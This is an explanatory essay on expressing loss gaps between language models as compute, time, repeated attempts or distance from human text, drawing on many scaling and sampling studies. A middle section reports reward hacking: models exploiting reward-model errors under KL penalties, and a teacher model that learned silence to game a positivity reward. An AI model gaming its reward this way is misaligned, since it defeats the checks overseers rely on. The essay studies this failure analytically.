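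Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran the experiment directly at small scale. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. Better data was worth 12.0 times the compute, and better recipes were worth 3.7 times. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44 times over six years, or a little under a doubling each year. These models used at most 10^19 operations, a tiny amount by current standards. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also argue that better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an efficiency figure from small models can't capture.

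They scored their models on benchmarks because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair comparison between models with different training data. The same objection applies to OpenAI's series. If the company has been adding more code to its training data, its models' loss on code will fall even if they have improved little at anything else, and the formula will count this as extra effective compute. Ivanov's results ease this concern somewhat, since the relation between loss, release date and benchmark scores in open models was much the same whether the loss was on code or on web text.

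### A race to a fixed loss

All the conversions so far need a fitted curve. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan set up in 2024, avoids that by fixing the loss and measuring the time. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on a fixed collection of web text. They all use eight chips of the same type, and they are timed until the loss on held-out text reaches 3.28 nats. Because the random seed affects the final loss, a new record must include enough repeated runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

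The starting recipe took 45 minutes in May 2024. By that November the record was about 5 minutes, a ninefold speedup in under six months, and early in 2025 it dropped below 3. Calculating these ratios doesn't require guessing an exponent or a floor. The speedups came partly from better learning and partly from better use of the chips. An early record came from a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text, which let the model learn more from each pass. The twelfth record came largely from a faster way of computing attention.

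The ninefold figure probably overstates progress at the frontier. When a full training run takes minutes, contestants can try hundreds of ideas, and the public record includes only those that worked. A trick that helps a model of this size may not help a model thousands of times larger.

### The conversion in reverse

Interpretability researchers have used the same arithmetic to express a drop in quality. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time, drawn from a very large dictionary, in the hope that people can recognise what each feature means. To test how much the description leaves out, researchers replace part of the model's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much the model's loss rises as it predicts text. It is hard to tell from the loss alone whether an increase of, say, 0.08 nats is large.

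Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) converted a loss increase into compute in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by using a scaling curve to find how much compute would train a model to the same loss. When they inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. With the exponent of 0.178, a tenfold cut in compute raises the excess loss by about half. For a model like Chinchilla, whose excess loss is 0.157 nats by the corrected formula, an increase of only about 0.08 nats would therefore be equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute.

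OpenAI took the result as a sign that the sparse autoencoder was missing much of what GPT-4 does. The compute figure didn't show what was missing or whether it mattered for any particular use, and later work tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built a set of such tests, *SAEBench*, and found that improvements on the usual measures, including how little the autoencoders raise the model's loss, did not reliably make them more useful. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and gave research on them lower priority.

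### Converting a loss gap to time

To express a loss gap as time, divide it by the rate at which the loss has been falling. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. (The fit leaves out the unreleased model.) For OpenAI's gap this gives

0.029 / 0.022 = 1.32 years, or about 16 months

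0.029 / 0.156 = 0.19 years, or about 10 weeks

Both answers are correct, though they differ by a factor of seven. Which one to use depends on which period you treat as normal. The faster rate is uncertain because it rests on less than a year of models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. If the earlier rate is held at 0.022, the gap would equal 7 to 17 weeks at the newer pace.

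There is a case for using neither rate. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. If so, the early rate is low because research gains weren't reaching the finished models, and the later rate is high because OpenAI was catching up, which may not last. gw offers this as the default explanation without claiming to have proved it. If gw is right, "10 weeks of progress" doesn't imply that another improvement of 0.029 will follow in the next 10 weeks.

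Time conversions also make a given gap sound more impressive when progress is slower. This gap is worth 16 months at the old rate only because OpenAI's loss barely changed for years.

### Inputs and abilities

Neither conversion measures how well the model performs tasks. "1.9 times the compute" is how much the old method would have needed to reach the new loss, and "10 weeks" is how long a step of that size has recently taken. To infer what the model can do from either figure, we would need to know how much that much compute or time improves capabilities, and this varies. In one comparison of two models on one test, from 2022, Chinchilla had a predicted advantage of 0.026 nats over Gopher and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, which was more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

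The conversions can also miss a large change in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose base models had roughly the same loss. Either conversion would therefore show o3 as equivalent to no extra compute or time. Yet GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Similarly, thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

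An estimate of effective compute therefore depends on whether it comes from loss or from benchmarks. o3 has about as much effective compute as GPT-4o when estimated from loss, but far more when estimated from benchmarks. Ivanov measured how quickly the two estimates can diverge. Among 19 open reasoning models, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year at the same base-model loss, about half as fast as the scores of the best open models overall.

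## How many attempts by a weaker model match one by a stronger model?

A weaker model can partly make up for its weakness by trying again. If GPT-6.2 Astra writes a program that fails its tests, a programmer can run the model ten more times and keep any version that passes. Another way to express a loss gap is therefore the number of attempts Astra would need to do as well as one attempt by OpenAI's unreleased model.

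A standard formula converts the KL divergence between two models into a number of attempts. For a gap of 0.029 nats per token, it gives about 18 attempts for a 100-token answer and 2 million for a 500-token answer. These figures are usually misleading, but the arithmetic behind them is useful because it shows that a small divergence is enough for a large change in behaviour.

### Imitating one model with draws from another

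Suppose we want an answer like one from a stronger model, B, but can generate answers only with a weaker model, A. We can have A write n answers, weight each answer x by B(x)/A(x), the ratio of the probabilities that B and A give it, and pick one at random in proportion to the weights. An answer that A writes much more rarely than B does gets a large weight, which makes up for its rarity. If n is large enough, the pick is practically a draw from B.

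How large n must be depends on D(B‖A), the average of ln[B(x)/A(x)] over answers that B writes. Suppose this log ratio is close to its average, D, for nearly all of B's answers, and call those B's typical answers. A gives each of them about e^−D times the probability that B does. Adding up over all the typical answers,

A's chance of writing a typical answer ≈ e^−D × B's chance of writing one ≈ e^−D

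so A has to write about e^D answers before we can expect one of the kind that B usually writes.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved a careful version of this in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. Importance sampling uses weighted draws from one distribution to estimate averages over another. They showed that about e^D draws are necessary and sufficient, with a margin of a few multiples of s in the exponent if the log ratio typically differs from its average by s nats. Their theorem is about estimating averages, not choosing a single answer, but too small a sample fails in both cases because none of the draws lands where B's probability is concentrated.

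The margin can be wide. The bent coin from the earlier example differs from a fair one by 0.029 nats per toss, so imitating 500 tosses of it takes about e^14.5, or 2 million, sequences from the fair coin. But the log ratio typically differs from its average by 5.3 nats, and a margin of that size in either direction gives a range from about 10,000 to about 400 million sequences.

Statisticians often choose a sample size based on the variance of the weights, which can result in far more draws than necessary. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a case where the expected squared error is infinite but the KL divergence is finite. The divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, so a few very large weights affect it much less than they affect the variance.

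The procedure also needs an ideal selector that can calculate B(x)/A(x) for every answer. Anyone who can calculate that ratio already has model B and could use it instead.

### Why 2 million attempts is usually the wrong answer

To apply the formula to OpenAI's models, assume that the unreleased model's divergence from Astra equals the loss gap of 0.029 nats per token.

| Length of answer | Total divergence | Attempts by Astra |
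|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.29 nats | 1.3 |
| 100 tokens | 2.9 nats | 18 |
| 500 tokens | 14.5 nats | 2 million |
| 1,000 tokens | 29 nats | 4 trillion |

Five hundred tokens is perhaps 50 lines of code. It would be very surprising if a programmer needed 2 million attempts from one model to match one attempt from its successor at writing a program of that length.

The formula goes wrong mainly because it requires Astra to imitate everything about the newer model's answers, including variable names, comments and the order of the functions. A programmer only cares whether the code works. Suppose the newer model solves a certain task 60% of the time and Astra solves it 40% of the time (invented figures). With a test suite to pick out a working program, two attempts by Astra succeed 64% of the time, which is already better than one attempt by the newer model. The divergence between the two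 models' pass/fail results is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.08 nats

The other 14.4 nats concern which of the many working or broken programs each model writes.

The formula does give a useful ceiling on the number of attempts in one case, when the newer model always solves the task. Sorting answers into passes and failures can never increase the divergence, so if the newer model's divergence from Astra on that task is 14.5 nats, Astra must succeed at least once in every 2 million attempts on average. The ceiling is much higher for a task that the newer model solves only some of the time.

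The table's assumption is also doubtful, because OpenAI measured the gap on its own codebase rather than on text the newer model wrote. The true divergence could be well above 0.029 per token, or below it.

Even the correct divergence would be only an average over answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose looking at the whole distribution of the log ratio. They define a model's coverage profile as

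Cov_N = share of the target's answers x for which target(x)/model(x) is at least N

which is roughly the share of the target's answers that the model can't match in N attempts. Lower is better. To see how this differs from the KL divergence, suppose the log ratio between the newer model and Astra is 14.5 for every answer. Astra then needs about 2 million attempts each time. Now suppose it is zero for nine answers in ten and 145 for the tenth. The average is still 14.5, but one attempt is enough 90% of the time, and no feasible number of attempts helps with the rest.

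Chen and colleagues prove that roughly e^(D/ε) attempts are enough to keep the failure rate down to ε. For a divergence D of 14.5 nats and a failure rate of 10%, that is e^145, or about 10^63, which is too many to be useful. Their experiments on a graph-reasoning task suggest that the guarantee is far too pessimistic. When they lengthened the task, a trained model's divergence from its training distribution grew in proportion, but its coverage stayed about the same. They also found that coverage could get worse during training while the divergence kept improving, so the model with the lowest loss was not the best one for repeated attempts.

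### Best-of-n sampling

In practice, the selector is a test suite, a person, or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Best-of-n sampling means drawing n answers and keeping the one the selector scores highest. We can treat the model and its selector together as a new model, and calculate how much its distribution of answers differs from the original model's.

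Rank all the answers the model might give from worst to best, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its density is 1 throughout. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density is n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average log ratio of the two densities over the selected answers:

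D(best-of-n‖model) = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n for the best of n answers.

| n | Divergence, at most | Per token, if the answer has 500 tokens | Chance of beating a fresh single answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 0.0004 | 67% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 0.0037 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 0.0118 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 nats | 0.0200 | 99.998% |

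These figures are about 1 nat lower than ln n for large n, so they don't quite match the e^D rule. Drawing an answer at random from the top eighteenth of the ranking would give a distribution ln 18, or 2.9 nats, from the original model. Taking the best of 18 answers moves only 1.95 nats, because about 36% of the time none of the 18 falls in the top eighteenth. Moving 2.9 nats takes the best of 48.

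The formula appeared as an exact result in a footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to write summaries that people liked and tested selection from up to 2,048 candidates. Many later papers repeated it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper limit. Its counterexample is a model that can give only two answers, each half of the time. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, which is a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. For 1,000 attempts, the formula gives 5.91 nats.

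The error comes from drawing the same answer more than once. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no answer has a probability above δ. For 1,000 attempts, and answers that each have a probability below one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. The formula is very accurate for long answers, as long as the scorer gives each one a different score. It is badly wrong for multiple-choice questions and for pass/fail tests, where extra attempts change nothing after the first pass. If a model passes 40% of the time and we keep its first passing answer, the divergence never exceeds ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats.

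The per-token column isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.029, even though both are in nats per token. The column gives the distance between a model and a more selective version of the same model. Researchers use the same measure to track how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its starting point. OpenAI's 0.029 is the difference in how well two models predict a fixed body of code. Selecting answers that pass tests doesn't make a model better at predicting ordinary text, and may make it worse, because pretraining has already fitted the model to such text. This is one reason two models with nearly equal pretraining losses can have very different abilities after post-training.

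### How far a small divergence can move behaviour

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one answer out of a million, and someone makes a version that always does it by discarding all its other answers. Each remaining answer becomes a million times as likely, so the log ratio is always ln 1,000,000, and the new version's divergence from the original is 13.8 nats. Over a 1,000-token answer, that is 0.014 nats per token, about half of OpenAI's loss gap.

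Making the behaviour common, but not certain, costs far less. Raising its probability from p to q, and leaving everything else in proportion, costs

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

| How often the behaviour occurs afterwards | Total divergence | Per token over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of answers | 0.08 nats | 0.00008 |
| 50% of answers | 6.2 nats | 0.006 |
| Every answer | 13.8 nats | 0.014 |

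A 10,000-fold increase in a dangerous behaviour therefore raises the total loss over the whole answer by less than a tenth of a nat, which no one could spot in a per-token average.

This matters because developers use KL divergence as a safeguard. When they train a model to earn high scores from a reward model, they commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model diverges from its starting point. The reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from, and the penalty is supposed to stop the model being trained from learning to give strange answers that wrongly score well.

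Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the divergence grows. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgements, and then optimised a language model against these imitations. The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the imitation's score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the gold score followed

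best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model, among other things. They had worked out the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

The square root can be seen in the simple case where the scores of a model's answers follow a bell curve. Raising the average by m standard deviations then takes m²/2 nats. Half a nat raises it by one standard deviation, 2 nats by two, and 8 nats by four, so even a fraction of a nat can raise the average considerably. Real scores follow a bell curve only loosely. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) scored 8,192 responses to each prompt and found systematic departures from the curve, especially among the best and worst answers.

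The curves also depend on the method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had already reported that, at equal reward, models trained by reinforcement learning ended up further from their starting point than best-of-n did, while people judged the summaries to be about equally good. A given number of nats therefore doesn't represent a fixed amount of improvement. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model.

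### Whether a KL penalty keeps a model safe

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score a model could reach at a given divergence. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose one answer in a million gets a mistaken score of 1,000, and the rest score about zero. If the model learns to give such answers 1% of the time, its average score rises by 10, with a divergence of 0.08 nats from the original model. If one answer in 100 million gets a mistaken score of 10,000, the model can gain the same 10 points by giving those answers 0.1% of the time, with a divergence of only 0.01 nats. With a heavy enough tail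 of errors, the measured reward can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the answers are no more useful than before.

The result depends on that heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's true quality, loosening the penalty improves that quality. The two open reward models they examined seemed to have light tails. They searched for high-scoring token strings to exploit one of them, but using the best string 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only 0.026. However, their assumption that errors are unrelated to quality probably doesn't hold in practice, and future reward sources may have heavier tails.

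Another weakness lies in the starting model itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The starting model was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, and a hard limit kept the trained model's total divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token transcript. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The trained teachers learned to say almost nothing, so that the student would say nothing either. Switching to silence used much of the allowed divergence in the first few turns, but staying silent after that added very little. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, to fit more rewards into the transcript.

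When Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare the conversations, it preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat version's about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version's 89% of the time. They also point out that e^10 is about 22,000, and it is hard to believe that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student's worries with silence. The trained model was therefore probably much further from human behaviour than from the base model, which was the only distance the penalty limited.

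Their explanation is that a good predictor in an unfamiliar situation can't rule out behaviour that the people it learned from would never show, so it must give such behaviour some probability, especially if it is simple. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that behaviour. They proved that, for an idealised predictor, this loophole remains however much human data it was trained on. Current systems are too weak to show the full theoretical failure, and the experiment confirms only parts of the argument. As a remedy, they propose a base model that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody has a practical way to build one.

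Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token. In their tests, a longer conversation with the same total budget had lower divergence per token, but its proportion of empty replies was at least as high. A per-token limit would have made the longer conversation look safer.

### Measured trade-offs between attempts and model strength

To find out what repeated attempts are really worth, researchers run them. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. For a single problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

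pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is an average over many problems, so the effect of extra attempts depends on how p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, varies between them. Consider two models that both score 40% with one attempt. The first has a 40% chance on every problem, so ten attempts raise its score to 99%. The second always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, so its score is still 40% after ten attempts.

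*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The models it tested are now far behind the best, but few later studies have tried as many attempts on as many different tasks.

| Task | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (fixing real software bugs) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
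| CodeContests | Every Pythia model tested | 0% | 0% with 10,000 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |

With 250 attempts, a weaker model scored well above the best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time, which solved 43% of the problems. When each model used the same software tools, five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6%, compared with 24.0% for one attempt by GPT-4o and 26.7% for one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five attempts also cost less than a third as much as one attempt by either of those models.

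Repeated attempts helped the Pythia models much more on some tasks than on others. They solved none of the programming problems, and Brown and colleagues suspect the models had seen too little code in training. The researchers judged MATH attempts only by their final answers, so some of the 57% probably came from lucky guesses.

They also found that models from the same family traced S-shaped curves when success was plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. The curves had similar slopes but were shifted sideways. On a given task, a weaker model therefore needed roughly a fixed multiple of a stronger model's attempts to match its success rate. OpenAI could measure that multiple for Astra and its unreleased model on any set of tasks that can be checked automatically. That would be a far better answer than e^D, though it would apply only to those tasks.

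### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Pass@k results have become the main evidence in a dispute about post-training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and sometimes solved problems that the trained models could not. The paper concluded that the base models could already produce every line of reasoning the trained models used, and that training had only made the successful ones more likely.

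If that is right, this kind of reinforcement learning works much like best-of-n sampling built into the model. The trained model produces in one attempt what the base model could have produced in many, but its outputs may be less varied.

Two studies from 2026 found exceptions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that use tools to look things up over several steps. As the number of attempts grew, the trained agent's lead over the base model widened instead of disappearing. Training mostly improved how the agent combined the information it found, and had less effect on what it searched for. This suggests that some tasks require a series of steps that the base model can't reliably put together.

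*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning tends to keep a model within the base model's range. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, and those are the problems that require new ways of reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of problems during training, can extend the model's range.

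The disagreement is partly about how many attempts to allow. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible answer some probability would eventually solve any problem, so "already in the base model" has to mean "within some number of attempts". If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly record it as unsolved. A version that solves the problem reliably would then seem to have gained a new ability, even though the base model could already solve it given enough attempts. Whether the ability is new matters little to someone worried about misuse, because few people would make the million attempts the base model needs.

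By the same reasoning, a small improvement in pretraining could have large effects later. Suppose a new base model raises the success rate on a hard task from one in a million to one in a thousand. A user who tries the task once will almost certainly see no difference. But if a developer makes 1,000 attempts during reinforcement learning, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.1% to 63%, so training is much more likely to have successful attempts to reinforce. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a model's best-of-n performance is a good guide to how well it will do after reinforcement learning. To find out whether its 0.029 improvement in loss brought such gains, OpenAI would have to count successes over many attempts by both base models.

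### When no reliable checker exists

A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Test suites can identify it for many programs, and proof checkers can for formal mathematics. Most other work has no equivalent check, so extra attempts soon stop helping.

To measure how much is lost, Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, many attempts at problems from MATH. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also selected answers without using the reference solutions, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model. With the best of these methods, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. Majority voting fails whenever the model gives the same wrong answer more often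 than the right one, and more attempts only make that wrong answer more likely to win. A reward model has to pick out a rare correct answer from thousands of wrong ones, some of which it will rate more highly.

Even a fairly good checker can accept mostly wrong answers if correct ones are rare. Suppose a weaker model is right once in 10,000 attempts, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the checker will accept about one correct answer and 100 wrong ones. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but still only about 1% of them are correct. If a stronger model is right half the time, about 99% of its answers that the same checker accepts are correct. The weaker model can't match that without a better checker, however many attempts it makes.

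Some tasks also allow only one attempt, so the weaker model has to be judged by its success rate on the first attempt. An agent that deletes the wrong database can't try again, and neither can a negotiator who has insulted the other side.

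## How far is a model's loss from human performance?

We can describe a loss gap in terms of computing power, time or repeated attempts, but these all compare one model with another. A comparison with people would mean more to most readers, and anyone who wants to limit AI relative to human ability needs one. There are two ways to compare a model's loss with people, and they give opposite results. Even small language models are better than people at predicting text. But if we measure how closely a model's text resembles human text, every model falls short of people, who have no excess loss because their text is the standard.

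### People as predictors

Shannon estimated the entropy of English in his 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. His tables of letter frequencies covered only groups of up to three letters, so he drew on readers' knowledge of the language. A reader guessed each character of an unfamiliar passage, choosing from 26 letters and the space, until they got it right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took. In one passage of 102 characters, the reader got 79 right on the first guess.

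These counts reveal the entropy because they hold the same information as the text. If the reader had an identical twin who would make exactly the same guesses, the twin could reconstruct the passage from the counts alone. Most of the counts are 1, which makes the list easy to compress. Shannon calculated an upper limit on the entropy from how often each count occurred, and a lower limit from a related formula. When readers could see about 100 preceding letters, their first guess was right 80% of the time, and the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

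This range describes the text rather than a human loss, because Shannon's readers only ranked the possibilities and never gave probabilities. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested 60 people on the task that models perform, guessing the next token in random web pages. Some of the participants were staff or advisers of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

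Being good at guessing the most likely token doesn't guarantee a low loss, because loss depends on the probability given to the true token. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so in another game players gave ratios instead. They saw the true next token beside one generated by GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and said how likely each was to be the real one. Ratios are enough to calculate a probability. If a player thinks "music" is half as likely as "chocolate" and "dogs" a quarter as likely, and no other token is possible, the probability of "chocolate" is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%.

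Shlegeris and colleagues estimated from 1,640 such comparisons that people have a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. This result is weaker than the first because players could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. The researchers' earlier post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, also notes that their estimate of human perplexity is higher than Shannon's range, which converts to 7 to 60 per token. Shannon's subjects, his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, may have been better at the game or had more practice.

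A commonly cited 2020 slide put humans ahead of GPT-3, with a perplexity of about 12 against 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a curve fitted to the scores of much weaker models and extended far beyond them. The two figures also came from different texts.

### Why better prediction didn't make models more capable

GPT-2 predicted text better than people did, yet it wrote much less coherently. Writing well takes only one good continuation, while predicting well means assigning the right probability to every plausible one, including choices of wording that have little to do with whether the text makes sense. Predicting web text also takes broad knowledge of names and facts, and a model can store far more of these than a person can. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model could therefore predict text better than people and still plan poorly.

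Predicting a text can arguably take more ability than writing it. Someone can choose two 300-digit prime numbers, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a reader would have to factorise a 600-digit number. A scientist can report a surprising result after seeing it happen, but a predictor has to work it out before reading it. So training on human text doesn't necessarily limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote it.

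We can learn little from the argument about how far any particular model has progressed. A model that can't factorise the number incurs the loss on those digits, and training improves its predictions of easier tokens instead.

### Telling a model's text from human text

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposes the Direct Approach, a way to make forecasts from how closely a model's text resembles human text. It starts from the excess loss, which equals the per-token KL divergence between human text and the model.

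Imagine an ideal judge who knows the exact probabilities that people and the model would give to every token. The judge reads a text and starts with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token multiplies the odds in favour of a person by

(probability under human text) / (probability under the model)

If a person did write the text, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by the excess loss with each token. The judge therefore reaches odds of R to 1 after about

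tokens needed = ln R / excess loss

For 10-to-1 odds, ln R is 2.30. An excess loss of 0.05 nats then requires about 46 tokens, and 0.01 nats requires about 230. (Barnett and Besiroglu's full formula also allows for judges who reach the threshold on the wrong side. It gives 38 and 188.)

For OpenAI's two models, the answer depends on the unknown entropy of the test code.

| Assumed floor | Tokens to identify GPT-6.2 Astra | Tokens to identify the unreleased model |
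|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.65 | 21 | 28 |
| 0.70 | 38 | 72 |

The floor can't be much above the newer model's loss, so Astra's excess loss must be at least about 0.029. An ideal judge would then need at most 79 tokens, perhaps eight lines of code, to tell OpenAI's codebase from Astra's imitation of it.

### Human judges and human work

Real judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu model this by dividing each update to the log odds by a "slowdown factor". A judge with a slowdown factor of 10 needs ten times as many tokens as the ideal judge. On average, this is equivalent to noticing only a tenth of the clues.

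Nobody had measured the factor, so Epoch AI, the research institute behind the Direct Approach, polled its staff. Their estimate had a median of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. Barnett and Besiroglu also designed an experiment to replace this estimate. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop once they were 90% sure who wrote it.

Inferring usefulness from resemblance requires assuming that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's chess from another grandmaster's, and most games end well before that, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, because any weakness would have revealed the difference sooner. By the same reasoning, a model able to write scientific papers that experts can't tell from real ones could automate research.

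Epoch AI estimates that the average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long. If human judges have a slowdown of 53, a model that can fool them for a whole paper must fool an ideal judge for about 105 tokens. Its excess loss would have to be no more than about 0.022 nats, compared with Chinchilla's 0.157. By the corrected scaling law, a model trained by the same methods would need roughly 65,000 times Chinchilla's compute to reach that loss.

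That figure is extremely sensitive to the slowdown. A slowdown of 290 reduces the multiple to about 5, while a slowdown of 10 raises it to around 800 million. These values come from the opinions of a few researchers and have not been tested. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge this, and think experiments could narrow the range by several orders of magnitude. They consider the length over which a model must fool the judge to be an even larger uncertainty than the scaling law.

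### Weak points in the argument

The floor matters here as much as it did for compute. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) calls it a "dangling parameter", because researchers can estimate it only together with the other parts of the scaling law. It may not be a fixed number. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) had models with 1 to 8 billion parameters play Shannon's game. With 100 characters of context, the models' average loss fell within Shannon's range. Shannon had thought that the entropy levelled off at about that point, but on web text the loss was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, though on poetry it did seem to level off.

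So the entropy of a long document may be well below the floor estimated from a fitted curve. If so, a model's true excess loss is larger than it appears, and an ideal judge who reads the whole document could identify the model sooner than the formula predicts.

A more basic problem is that the loss measures how well a model predicts human text. The model always sees the real preceding words, however badly it predicted them. When it writes on its own, it continues from its own words, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in its training data, where it makes more mistakes. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* stresses the difference between these two settings.

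The excess loss is D(human‖model), which determines how long the judge needs to recognise human text. How long the judge needs to recognise the model's own text depends on D(model‖human), which can be far larger and cannot be calculated from loss on human text. Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation includes both quantities, but the scaling law estimates only D(human‖model).

Sempere gives the example of rare but obvious giveaways. Suppose a model imitates people perfectly except that one token in 1,000 is something no person would write. Its excess loss is only 0.001 nats, so the formula predicts that a judge needs 2,300 tokens. But about half of the model's 700-token passages would contain a giveaway, and one is enough to show that a model wrote the passage. Sempere also doubts that human judges are slow by a constant factor, since they could learn how slow they are and correct for it. He suspects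 instead that they sometimes count evidence for one answer as evidence for the other.

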